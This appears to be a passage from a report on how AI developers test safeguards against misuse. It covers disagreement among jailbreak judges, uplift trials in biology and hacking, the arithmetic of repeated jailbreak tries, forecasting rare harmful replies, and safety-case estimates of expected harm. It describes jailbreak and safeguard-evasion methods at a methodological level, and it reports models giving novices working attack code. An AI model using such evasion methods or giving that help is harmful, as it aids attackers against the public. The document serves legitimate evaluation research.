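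How far ahead a developer has to plan also depends on whether it can respond after an attack. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because the defender can then train against that attack. A company that runs its own chatbot can use this advantage against fraud by testing against today's swindlers, watching for new tricks and updating its safeguards, though some frauds will succeed in the meantime. With biological weapons, the first successful attack might be a catastrophe, so tests need to include attackers more capable than any on record. A developer that releases a model's weights can't repair the copies people have downloaded, so it has to anticipate future attackers even for ordinary crimes.

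## Whether a forbidden answer helps someone do harm

A jailbreak matters only if the answer helps the attacker cause harm. The answer has to be correct, the attacker has to be able to use it, and it has to be better than anything they could have found without the model. Most safeguard tests don't measure whether the answer would help. They count a jailbreak as successful when a judge, usually a program, decides that the model gave an answer it should have withheld.

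### How judges decide that an attack worked

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging software.

The researchers then gave the same replies to eight judges taken from these papers. The simplest judge looks for typical refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success. Three are classifiers, and the other four are prompts for GPT-4o, only some of which give explicit criteria for harm. The replies came from two kinds of attack on two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests for each model. For one kind of attack, a researcher also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand.

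Of the 520 Llama 3 replies to that attack, a classifier from HarmBench labeled 1.9% as successes, OpenAI's moderation tool labeled 7.7%, and the researcher, working by hand, labeled 5%. The moderation tool flagged 32 refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons, while the HarmBench classifier missed 14 replies to requests for misinformation. Llama 3 would have appeared easier to break than Llama 2 according to the moderation tool and harder according to the HarmBench classifier, but the hand labels showed little difference between the two models.

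All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies (89%), but 918 of those were failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes. Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on the cutoff. One judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

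The models are old and small, and only one person did the labelling, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The disagreement between judges is more likely to persist, since Franco found a large spread among the five judges in the study of much newer Claude models.

Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the user asked from whether the result could cause harm, two questions that judges tend to mix. When labeling answers, the researcher weighed these differently depending on the subject. A fake news story counted as a success only if it could plausibly cause harm, but instructions for weapons or hacking counted even if they wouldn't work. This is a reasonable way to be strict about the gravest requests, but it means that a recorded "success" on a weapons question may be a set of instructions that doesn't work.

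In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse the collections of harmful requests used in red-team tests. They conclude that how these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context and the particular user. This is a serious gap in assessing misuse, because the same correct laboratory procedure may be useless to a beginner and already familiar to a virologist.

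### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model and randomly assign them to two groups, one with access to AI models and the internet and the other with only the internet. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be more capable or persistent, and their results would partly reflect those qualities. The internet-only group provides the comparison that the companies said GAO's test lacked.

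Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so both groups work on a harmless task that requires similar skills, such as producing a harmless virus with methods that also apply to dangerous ones. Ideally, the people who assess the results don't know which group produced them. This task may be easier than the real one because the organisers supply a working laboratory, or harder because they limit the time and forbid outside help.

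Early trials found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an exercise run by the research institute RAND, teams with and without a language model produced similarly viable attack plans.

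### Large gains on written tasks

Later models gave novices much more help with written work. The UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

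Like the headline figure from Zhang and colleagues, 4.7 is a ratio of odds. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply about 34% in the AI group. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply about 82%. Either would be a large improvement, but someone who writes a feasible protocol with a model's help may still be unable to carry it out.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology problems from about 5% to just over 17%. The study used eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group did better on seven of the eight. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat favors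 the novices.

The exception was a long virology design problem, on which the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. For this problem, the researchers had given every participant the published paper that explained the underlying method. They suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants did not have to find the right source. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from faster searching, and a person who already has a good textbook or a knowledgeable friend would gain less from AI.

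The trial was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people with technical backgrounds, each of whom typically did one coding task. Ten people without such backgrounds answered the questions in the other six sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternation controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer.

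Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or rejected correct ones. They were also overconfident. When people in the AI group said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for the internet group.

Because of this overconfidence, Zhang and colleagues think misleading answers may often deter misuse better than refusals. A determined user who is refused knows to try another way, while one who gets a plausible but wrong answer may pursue a method that fails. But a company that deliberately gave false answers would also mislead honest researchers whose questions looked suspicious, and bad advice could cause a laboratory error that hurts someone.

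### What the novices reported about safeguards

According to the study's abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim. Software sorted the participants' written comments, and 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. Participants who didn't mention difficulty may not have had any, or may not have thought it worth writing down.

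The questions may also have triggered few refusals, since a question about a laboratory method need not look like a request for a weapon. The figure is fair evidence that novices could get help with sensitive biology from mid-2025 models, but not that nine in ten could defeat a safeguard that had blocked them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology, tested whether novices could turn such help into physical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups: 77 used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 used only the internet. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

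Participants had to work out how to do five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no procedures, and the stockroom list included materials they didn't need. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial estimated how much AI helps novices when classifiers don't stop them.

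The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from AI reducing the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

Almost everyone had expected more successes. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The trial's own paper gives a forecast of 27% success with AI and 12% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

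The individual tasks give some sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but this was one of many comparisons, so it could be a fluke. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group than the internet group. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

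The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift in laboratory work from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one. It also covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers had already bought the equipment and materials, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, as a real attacker could.

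### Why written and laboratory results disagree

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A written answer can't easily convey how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile. It fits this explanation that participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

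Wrong advice also explains part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks with researchers from RAND. They focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to assemble, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces but only 12 had then assembled them successfully, which looked like a failure of laboratory technique.

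But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. Nobody knows how the others would have done with correct advice, and they may have been less careful in general, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Still, a good part of the apparent skill barrier was a planning error that a better model could have prevented.

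The distinction matters because models are improving faster than the practical skills of untrained people. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, though better advice will help only people who ask for it and follow it.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience offers weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing results give this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that experts had expected beginners to find hard. The low completion rate for all three core tasks is evidence against it, because a person has to complete every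 step, and moderate difficulty at each one can stop nearly everybody.

The UK AI Security Institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help from a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. Even a link between use and success would not by itself show that the model helped, since a persistent person may both ask more questions and do better work.

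A newer study is too small to settle the disagreement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test that the company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Reflection asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten had Beam, and ten had Kimi K3, which was already available. The exercise was entirely on paper, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Comparing two models is a sensible way to test whether releasing another one adds to the danger. Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but showing that would require a third group with no AI.

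### Novices who try to hack

Trials in cybersecurity don't depend on participants' manual skill, but the early results were similar. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial conducted at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three multi-stage simulated attacks, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

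Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices can improve more and still finish well behind experienced intruders, so their larger gain doesn't necessarily conflict with the Cisco Talos logs, in which offenders with prior skill got the most out of AI.

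Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This could matter in real crime even if few novices complete an attack, because people who would have quit at the first obstacle without AI may continue long enough to learn.

This trial also measured the effect of safeguards more directly than the comments in the biology study did. Half of the people with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals therefore slowed people down, but the summary figures don't show how many people they stopped.

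RAND's next study suggests that these results were soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared AI agents with human participants on offensive cyber tasks. They found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking much more widely accessible than 2025's language models had, even to people without special expertise. An agent can carry out steps that a chatbot can only explain. If it carries out most of them, a novice's inability to follow instructions offers much less protection, and a trial in which people only chat with a model will underestimate the help available.

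### What experts and novices can each show

An expert can judge whether an answer is correct but can't show what a beginner would do with it. In Active Site's trial, a model recommended the wrong DNA pieces. An expert would have noticed the mistake, but many novices acted on the advice in the laboratory.

A novice can show what happens when someone tries to use an answer, but may not find the best way to get it. If a novice fails in a trial with ordinary safeguards, the safeguards may have held, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or the novice may have asked badly. The result also doesn't show how the novice would do with a jailbreak from someone more skilled. Researchers can address this by having experts get the answers and novices try to use them.

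| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Novices use a model with its usual safeguards | What an unaided novice gains | What they would gain with a borrowed jailbreak |
| Novices use a model with safeguards switched off | What a novice gains if the safeguards fail | How hard it is to make them fail |
| Novices use a jailbreak that experts supply | What a novice gains from someone else's method | How likely the novice is to obtain it |
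| Experts check the steps of a task, then novices attempt them | Which steps a novice can carry out | Whether the novice would have planned those steps |

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off, as Active Site did with its classifiers, shows how much the model can help a person when no defences intervene. An expert red team can then measure how long it takes to get past the defences. If novices gain almost nothing from the unguarded model, a jailbreak of the guarded one adds little to the danger they pose, so the time experts need matters much more when novices gain a great deal. A trial with novices doesn't measure the benefit to trained attackers, who might gain from advice that beginners can't follow.

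*Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang for an unskilled hacker who relies on other people's tools, used experts, software and novices to study eight hacking tasks. Experts confirmed that the steps of each task were feasible. The researchers then asked ten models for help one step at a time. The models rarely refused, even though they identified the safety concerns when asked about them separately, and most produced complete, working code. When 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, those with code to help them got nearly one step further on average. Judging the models' answers alone would not have shown how modest the gain was for the people using the code.

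A fuller design would compare four groups of novices. Suppose that 6% complete a stand-in task with only the internet, 8% with a safeguarded model, 15% with the same model and an expert's jailbreak, and 20% with the safeguards off. Without safeguards, the model raises the success rate by 14 percentage points over the internet alone. With safeguards, the gain is 2 points for novices working alone and 9 points for those given the jailbreak. A developer would learn far more from results like these than from an attack success rate, because they would show how both the jailbreak and the safeguards affect what people manage to do.

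The obstacle is the number of people required. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8% and 15%. In a commentary for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the people who ran Active Site's trial says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another AI model for the same participants to use is fairly easy, but adding several hundred participants is not.

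Researchers can save effort by testing only the steps that decide whether a project succeeds. Experts are well placed to identify these steps, and novices can then attempt them in days instead of months. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a similar focus for cybersecurity. But people may still fail to complete several steps in sequence even when each looks manageable, as happened in Active Site's laboratory.

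A harder problem is that these trials are slow. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was under way, so its results described older systems by the time they could be published. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. METR's commentary therefore proposes trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release still predict what people can do. If a later trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can still tighten the safeguards, unless it has already released the model's weights.

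## How test results carry over to a deployed system

A company with a finished model can't wait for an uplift trial, so it usually decides about release from quicker tests. These measure, for example, the share of harmful requests that got through or the hours an expert team needed. But the company wants to know how much harm people will do once anyone can use the system. To estimate that from the test results, it has to make assumptions about who will attack, how often and with what help.

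### When success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that comparisons of attack success rates are often flawed because the rates describe different quantities. A doctor who compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would learn little about which drug is better for the same reason. Two rates are comparable only if they describe the same quantity, and if the test requests and the judge measure that quantity accurately.

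Tests often differ in how many tries they allow per request. Huang and colleagues reported that their method broke a Llama 2 model on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method. But they generated one reply per request with the older method and 392 with their own, from which they kept the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

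*Comparison requires valid measurement* tested how well repeating a request works without a jailbreak. It used 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a study of 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one unchanged to a small Llama 2 model up to 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best method had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

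Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answers such requests will have a high attack success rate even if its answers are harmless.

A judge can also distort a comparison by making different mistakes about different systems. The measured success rate includes both the real successes that the judge catches and the failures that it wrongly flags as successes. Suppose that attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and that the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On system A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46% (38% + 8%). On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so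 the measured rate is 60% (45% + 15%). System B looks much weaker, although the two are equally strong. Researchers have seen a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Few of the figures in earlier sections meet these conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's seven hours, GAO's four failures on four platforms and Franco's 5% for tree search against Fable 5 differ in almost every respect, including the unit of measurement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's ranking of ten chatbots comes closer to meeting the conditions and deserves more trust than a ranking assembled from several studies.

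Much red-teaming doesn't need comparable rates at all, because its purpose is to find faults, and one confirmed success is enough for that.

### How instructions change the result

Two teams that attack the same model with the same number of tries can get different results if their instructions differ. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 used software. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

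For their experiment, the researchers then took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy), each at three levels of detail. This produced 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the same attacking model wrote and refined 100 attacks on each of five open-weight models, or 22,500 in total. After dropping faulty replies, the researchers had 20,812 results.

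| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Named harm: broad, intermediate, very specific | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Worked examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. In their statistical analysis, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds by about 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20%.

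This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the kind of harm is part of the instructions, but it also determines which safeguards the attack faces, and other tests have shown that protection varies greatly by subject. Changing the original template is closer to changing the wording alone, and a typical change of this kind multiplied the odds by only about 1.16. Second, all five targets were open-weight models. The choice of model would probably have mattered much more if the experiment had included a commercial system with several layers of monitoring. The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed leading commercial model and saw the same patterns, but at lower success rates.

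The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm, because they depend on only five templates. Templates with examples may have differed from the rest in some other way that helped the attackers. The attackers were software, and people might respond to instructions differently.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean a better test. Attacks on one model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a specific harm, such as making a particular poison. The broad instructions may have worked better because they let the attacker drift towards milder requests. A company could therefore lower its published rate by telling testers to concentrate on the most serious harms, or raise it by giving them broader instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions,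 or at least a description of them, with the results.

### From one try to fifty

A published rate often describes a single try, but an attacker can keep going. If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding, all of *k* independent tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past a safeguard, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. On these assumptions, a safeguard that stops 98% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who spends an afternoon trying to get past it.

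But a 2% rate across a set of requests is an average, and some requests may work more often than others. The table shows three invented sets of 100 requests, all with the same single-try rate.

| Where the 2% comes from | One try at a random request | 50 tries at that same request |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| 20 requests work 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 20% |
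| 2 requests always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

In the last case, repeating a request doesn't help because it either works the first time or never works. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on what they want. Someone who needs one particular answer has a 2% chance, but someone who would accept any answer on the list could try 50 different requests and have a 75% chance of hitting at least one of the two that work.

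Real models fall between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data from repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance of success rose with the number of tries as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests rose much more slowly, because the easy requests succeeded early, leaving only the hard ones. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model that eventually complied with every request.

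A developer can estimate this spread from a fairly small test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each request *n* times and fit a curve to how the chances vary between requests. They then predict what will happen after a larger number of tries, *N*:

share still unbroken after *N* tries = share unbroken after *n* tries × (*n* / *N*)^*α*

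The fitted number *α* is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one try. If 60% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, about 30% should remain unbroken after 1,000 tries. When the researchers used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models could presumably reverse in the same way, so a buyer who compares them on single tries may choose the one that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

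All these calculations assume that tries are independent, that the attacker learns nothing and that nobody intervenes. GAO's investigators adapted each message to the last reply, which probably raised their chances as they went along. But if the company bans the account after ten tries, the 64% chance falls to 18%, unless the attacker opens another account. The attacker also has to recognise the successful answer.

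### When nobody succeeds

Suppose 100 untrained people each spend an hour trying to get a dangerous answer, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, all 100 would fail about 5% of the time (0.97^100). A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians treat 3% as the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Medical researchers use the same shortcut, called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug is free of the side effect, and recommends asking how hard the researchers looked and how many patients they followed. Both questions also apply to jailbreak tests.

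A 3% limit can still allow many successes on a popular service. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one in a million of them seriously tries to get the dangerous answer in a given week. That would be 1,200 people, and at the upper limit of 3%, 36 of them would succeed.

The 36 is the upper limit of what the test can't rule out, and the true number could be zero. To lower that limit to one success a week, the company would need about 3,600 testers who all failed, more than 20 times the number of people in Active Site's laboratory trial. The calculation also depends on several assumptions.

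| Assumption | What breaks it | Effect on the ceiling of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| One user in a million tries | The figure is invented, and outsiders have no data on it | Rises or falls in proportion |
| The testers resemble the people who would try | Volunteers may care less about the answer and know fewer tricks | Too low |
| Users make the same request for the same length of time | They may return for weeks or ask for something easier | Too low |
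| Everyone works alone | Somebody posts a method that works | Possibly far too low |
| The live system has the same safeguards as the test copy | The live system may also ban people, and the company may change it | Too high if the test left out bans; unclear after a change |
| The judge notices every success | A judge that misses half of them doubles the limit | Too low, by half |

Most of these errors make the ceiling too low, so a company relying on such a test should assume that the true ceiling for 1,200 people is probably higher than 36. The assumption that everyone works alone matters most. If one of the 1,200 finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, the number of successes next week depends on how many of the others see it, and the company can no longer estimate that number from the 3%.

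### A few skilled people

Averages also hide differences between attackers. Suppose 1,000 casual offenders each have a 0.1% chance of success in a year and five specialists each have a 50% chance. On average, the casual offenders would have one success between them and the specialists 2.5, so five of the 1,005 people would account for about 70% of the harm.

A random sample of 100 from this group would contain none of the specialists about 59% of the time. In that case, the test would almost certainly produce no successful attacks, and the company would conclude that the safeguard was strong. Recruiting specialists on purpose and separately estimating how many such people might attack is a cheaper fix than adding more ordinary testers.

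With a million casual offenders, the same arithmetic gives 1,000 successes among them, and the five specialists hardly matter unless they share their methods. The first case is closer to biological weapons and the second to petty fraud. Supporters of expert red teams and supporters of testing with ordinary users are partly disagreeing about these numbers, which neither kind of test measures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

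Requests, like people, can vary widely in how effectively they elicit harmful output. A test of 1,000 requests may produce nothing harmful, while a live service that handles billions will receive some that are unusually effective. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how effective the strongest of those requests will be.

Their method uses requests that only rarely get a harmful answer. If the model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, a tester who sends it once will probably see only a refusal. The researchers instead sample many replies, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, to measure how often each request would get a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test and look at how these rise as requests get rarer.

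The pattern is regular enough to extrapolate. For each probability *p*, the researchers calculate a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the most dangerous requests, this score rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so −ln *p* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests and finds that the best request in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the best request in 10,000 will work nearly 5% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13% of the time.

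The researchers tested this forecasting method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a developer still learns far more from such a forecast than from a test that found nothing. Across all test sizes, forecasts of the single most dangerous request were too low 34% of the time, so they erred more often on the side of caution.

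Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a telltale word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective request would work more than half the time. This version requires hundreds of replies to each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a single request using fewer replies. The method steers the model towards harmful replies so that they turn up more often, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

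The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble those in the test but be more numerous. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, which their simulated ones did not. They also never tested a forecast covering more than about 1,000 times as many requests as the test behind it, whereas a popular service may receive millions of times as many. The method is therefore well suited to predicting how often familiar kinds of request will succeed at scale. It does not cover new types of attack, which still take inventive people or software to find.

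### From red-team hours to expected harm

Knowing exactly how often a safeguard will fail isn't enough to predict harm. A company can connect failure rates to harm in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do the harmful task from those based on safeguards for a model that can do it. The imaginary developer in the example by Clymer and colleagues has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so it needs to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a set level.

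Specialists in the threat first write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered. A red team of hired experts and bounty entrants then tries to get the answers from the guarded system, and the developer pays them according to how much they extract. They may search the internet or buy jailbreaks, as an attacker could. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of how many requests the person has fulfilled after each hour of work. Each answer earns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the unguarded model.

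The red team isn't banned during the test. Instead, a second team measures how much time bans would have added, experts adjust that figure for methods the second team can't legally try, and the developer adds the result to the curves. In the example, the developer also retrains the safeguards every day, so a real attacker who found a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers before it stopped working. The test therefore includes retraining after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

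The developer now knows roughly how much time the safeguards add to an attack. The next step is to estimate how many people would give up because of the delay. Experts estimate how many attempts there are each year, how long attackers will persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work and how much damage a success would do. Expected harm per year is then:

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

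The average accounts for how long different attackers keep trying. The safeguards change only how long an attacker needs. If someone would reach a certain chance of success after 30 days with the unguarded model, and the safeguards add 60 days, that person reaches the same chance after 90 days. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI system.

In an invented example, an attack needs 90 answers and a novice can use three a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unguarded model. The red team needs 40 days to get all 90 answers past the classifiers. In that time, the system would have banned each tester ten times, and a second team needs two days to regain access after each ban. The safeguards therefore add 60 days, for a total of 90. There are 20 attempts a year. Half of the attackers would work for 30 days, but only one in ten would work for 90. Of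 those who finish, 4% succeed.

The unguarded model would then lead to 20 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.4 successes a year, and the guarded one to 20 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.08. If there would have been 0.05 successes a year without AI, the unguarded model adds 0.35 and the guarded one adds 0.03. At $1 billion of damage per success, the added harm is $350 million a year without the safeguards and $30 million with them.

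The result depends heavily on figures that no red team can measure. If one attacker in five would persist for 90 days, rather than one in ten, the added harm rises from $30 million to $110 million, even though the safeguards and test results are the same. If the expected number of successes without AI is 0.07 rather than 0.05, the added harm falls from $30 million to $10 million.

| Input | Who supplies it in the example | How firm it is |
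|---|---|---|
| Time to get past refusals and classifiers | Expert red team and bounty entrants | Measured, but depends on who took part |
| Time lost to bans | A separate red team, with an adjustment by experts | Partly measured |
| Which answers an attacker needs, and how many a day | Specialists in the threat, helped by tests of the model and studies with novices | Informed judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Specialists, using tests of what the model can do | Informed judgement; uplift trials with novices could improve it |
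| Chance of success without AI | Specialists | Mostly a guess; the internet-only group in an uplift trial could improve it |
| Number of attempts and attackers' persistence | Specialists, through surveys | Guesses |
| Damage per success | Specialists | A guess |

Novices supply very little of the evidence in this scheme, even though the imagined attacker is a novice. The developer has more skilled people attack the safeguards, so that the measured time is shorter than a novice would need. This is cautious as long as the red team is at least as good as the people whose jailbreaks the novice might borrow. In the example, the developer tries to ensure this by letting the red team look for other people's jailbreaks too. Averaging the testers' curves could still hide the danger. If nine testers need three months and the tenth finds a universal jailbreak in a day, the tenth tester's result may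 be the best guide to what novices can do once the method spreads.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and admit that some are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. They assume that an AI system affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes, but in RAND's hacking trial, AI seemed to motivate novices to keep going. They also assume that the number of attempts stays fixed, but an AI system that makes an attack look feasible might attract people who would never have tried. Another assumption is that attempts are independent, which is false if one attacker teaches another.

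The researchers acknowledge that a safety case of this kind is hard to make when a few answers are enough to do significant harm. For crimes such as stalking and petty fraud, a company would do better to estimate how many people succeed within a few tries.

The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful because writing down the guesses lets a company see which ones determine the result and lets outsiders dispute them. A company that reports only that its experts needed 40 days has made similar guesses without stating them.

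### Correcting the estimate after release

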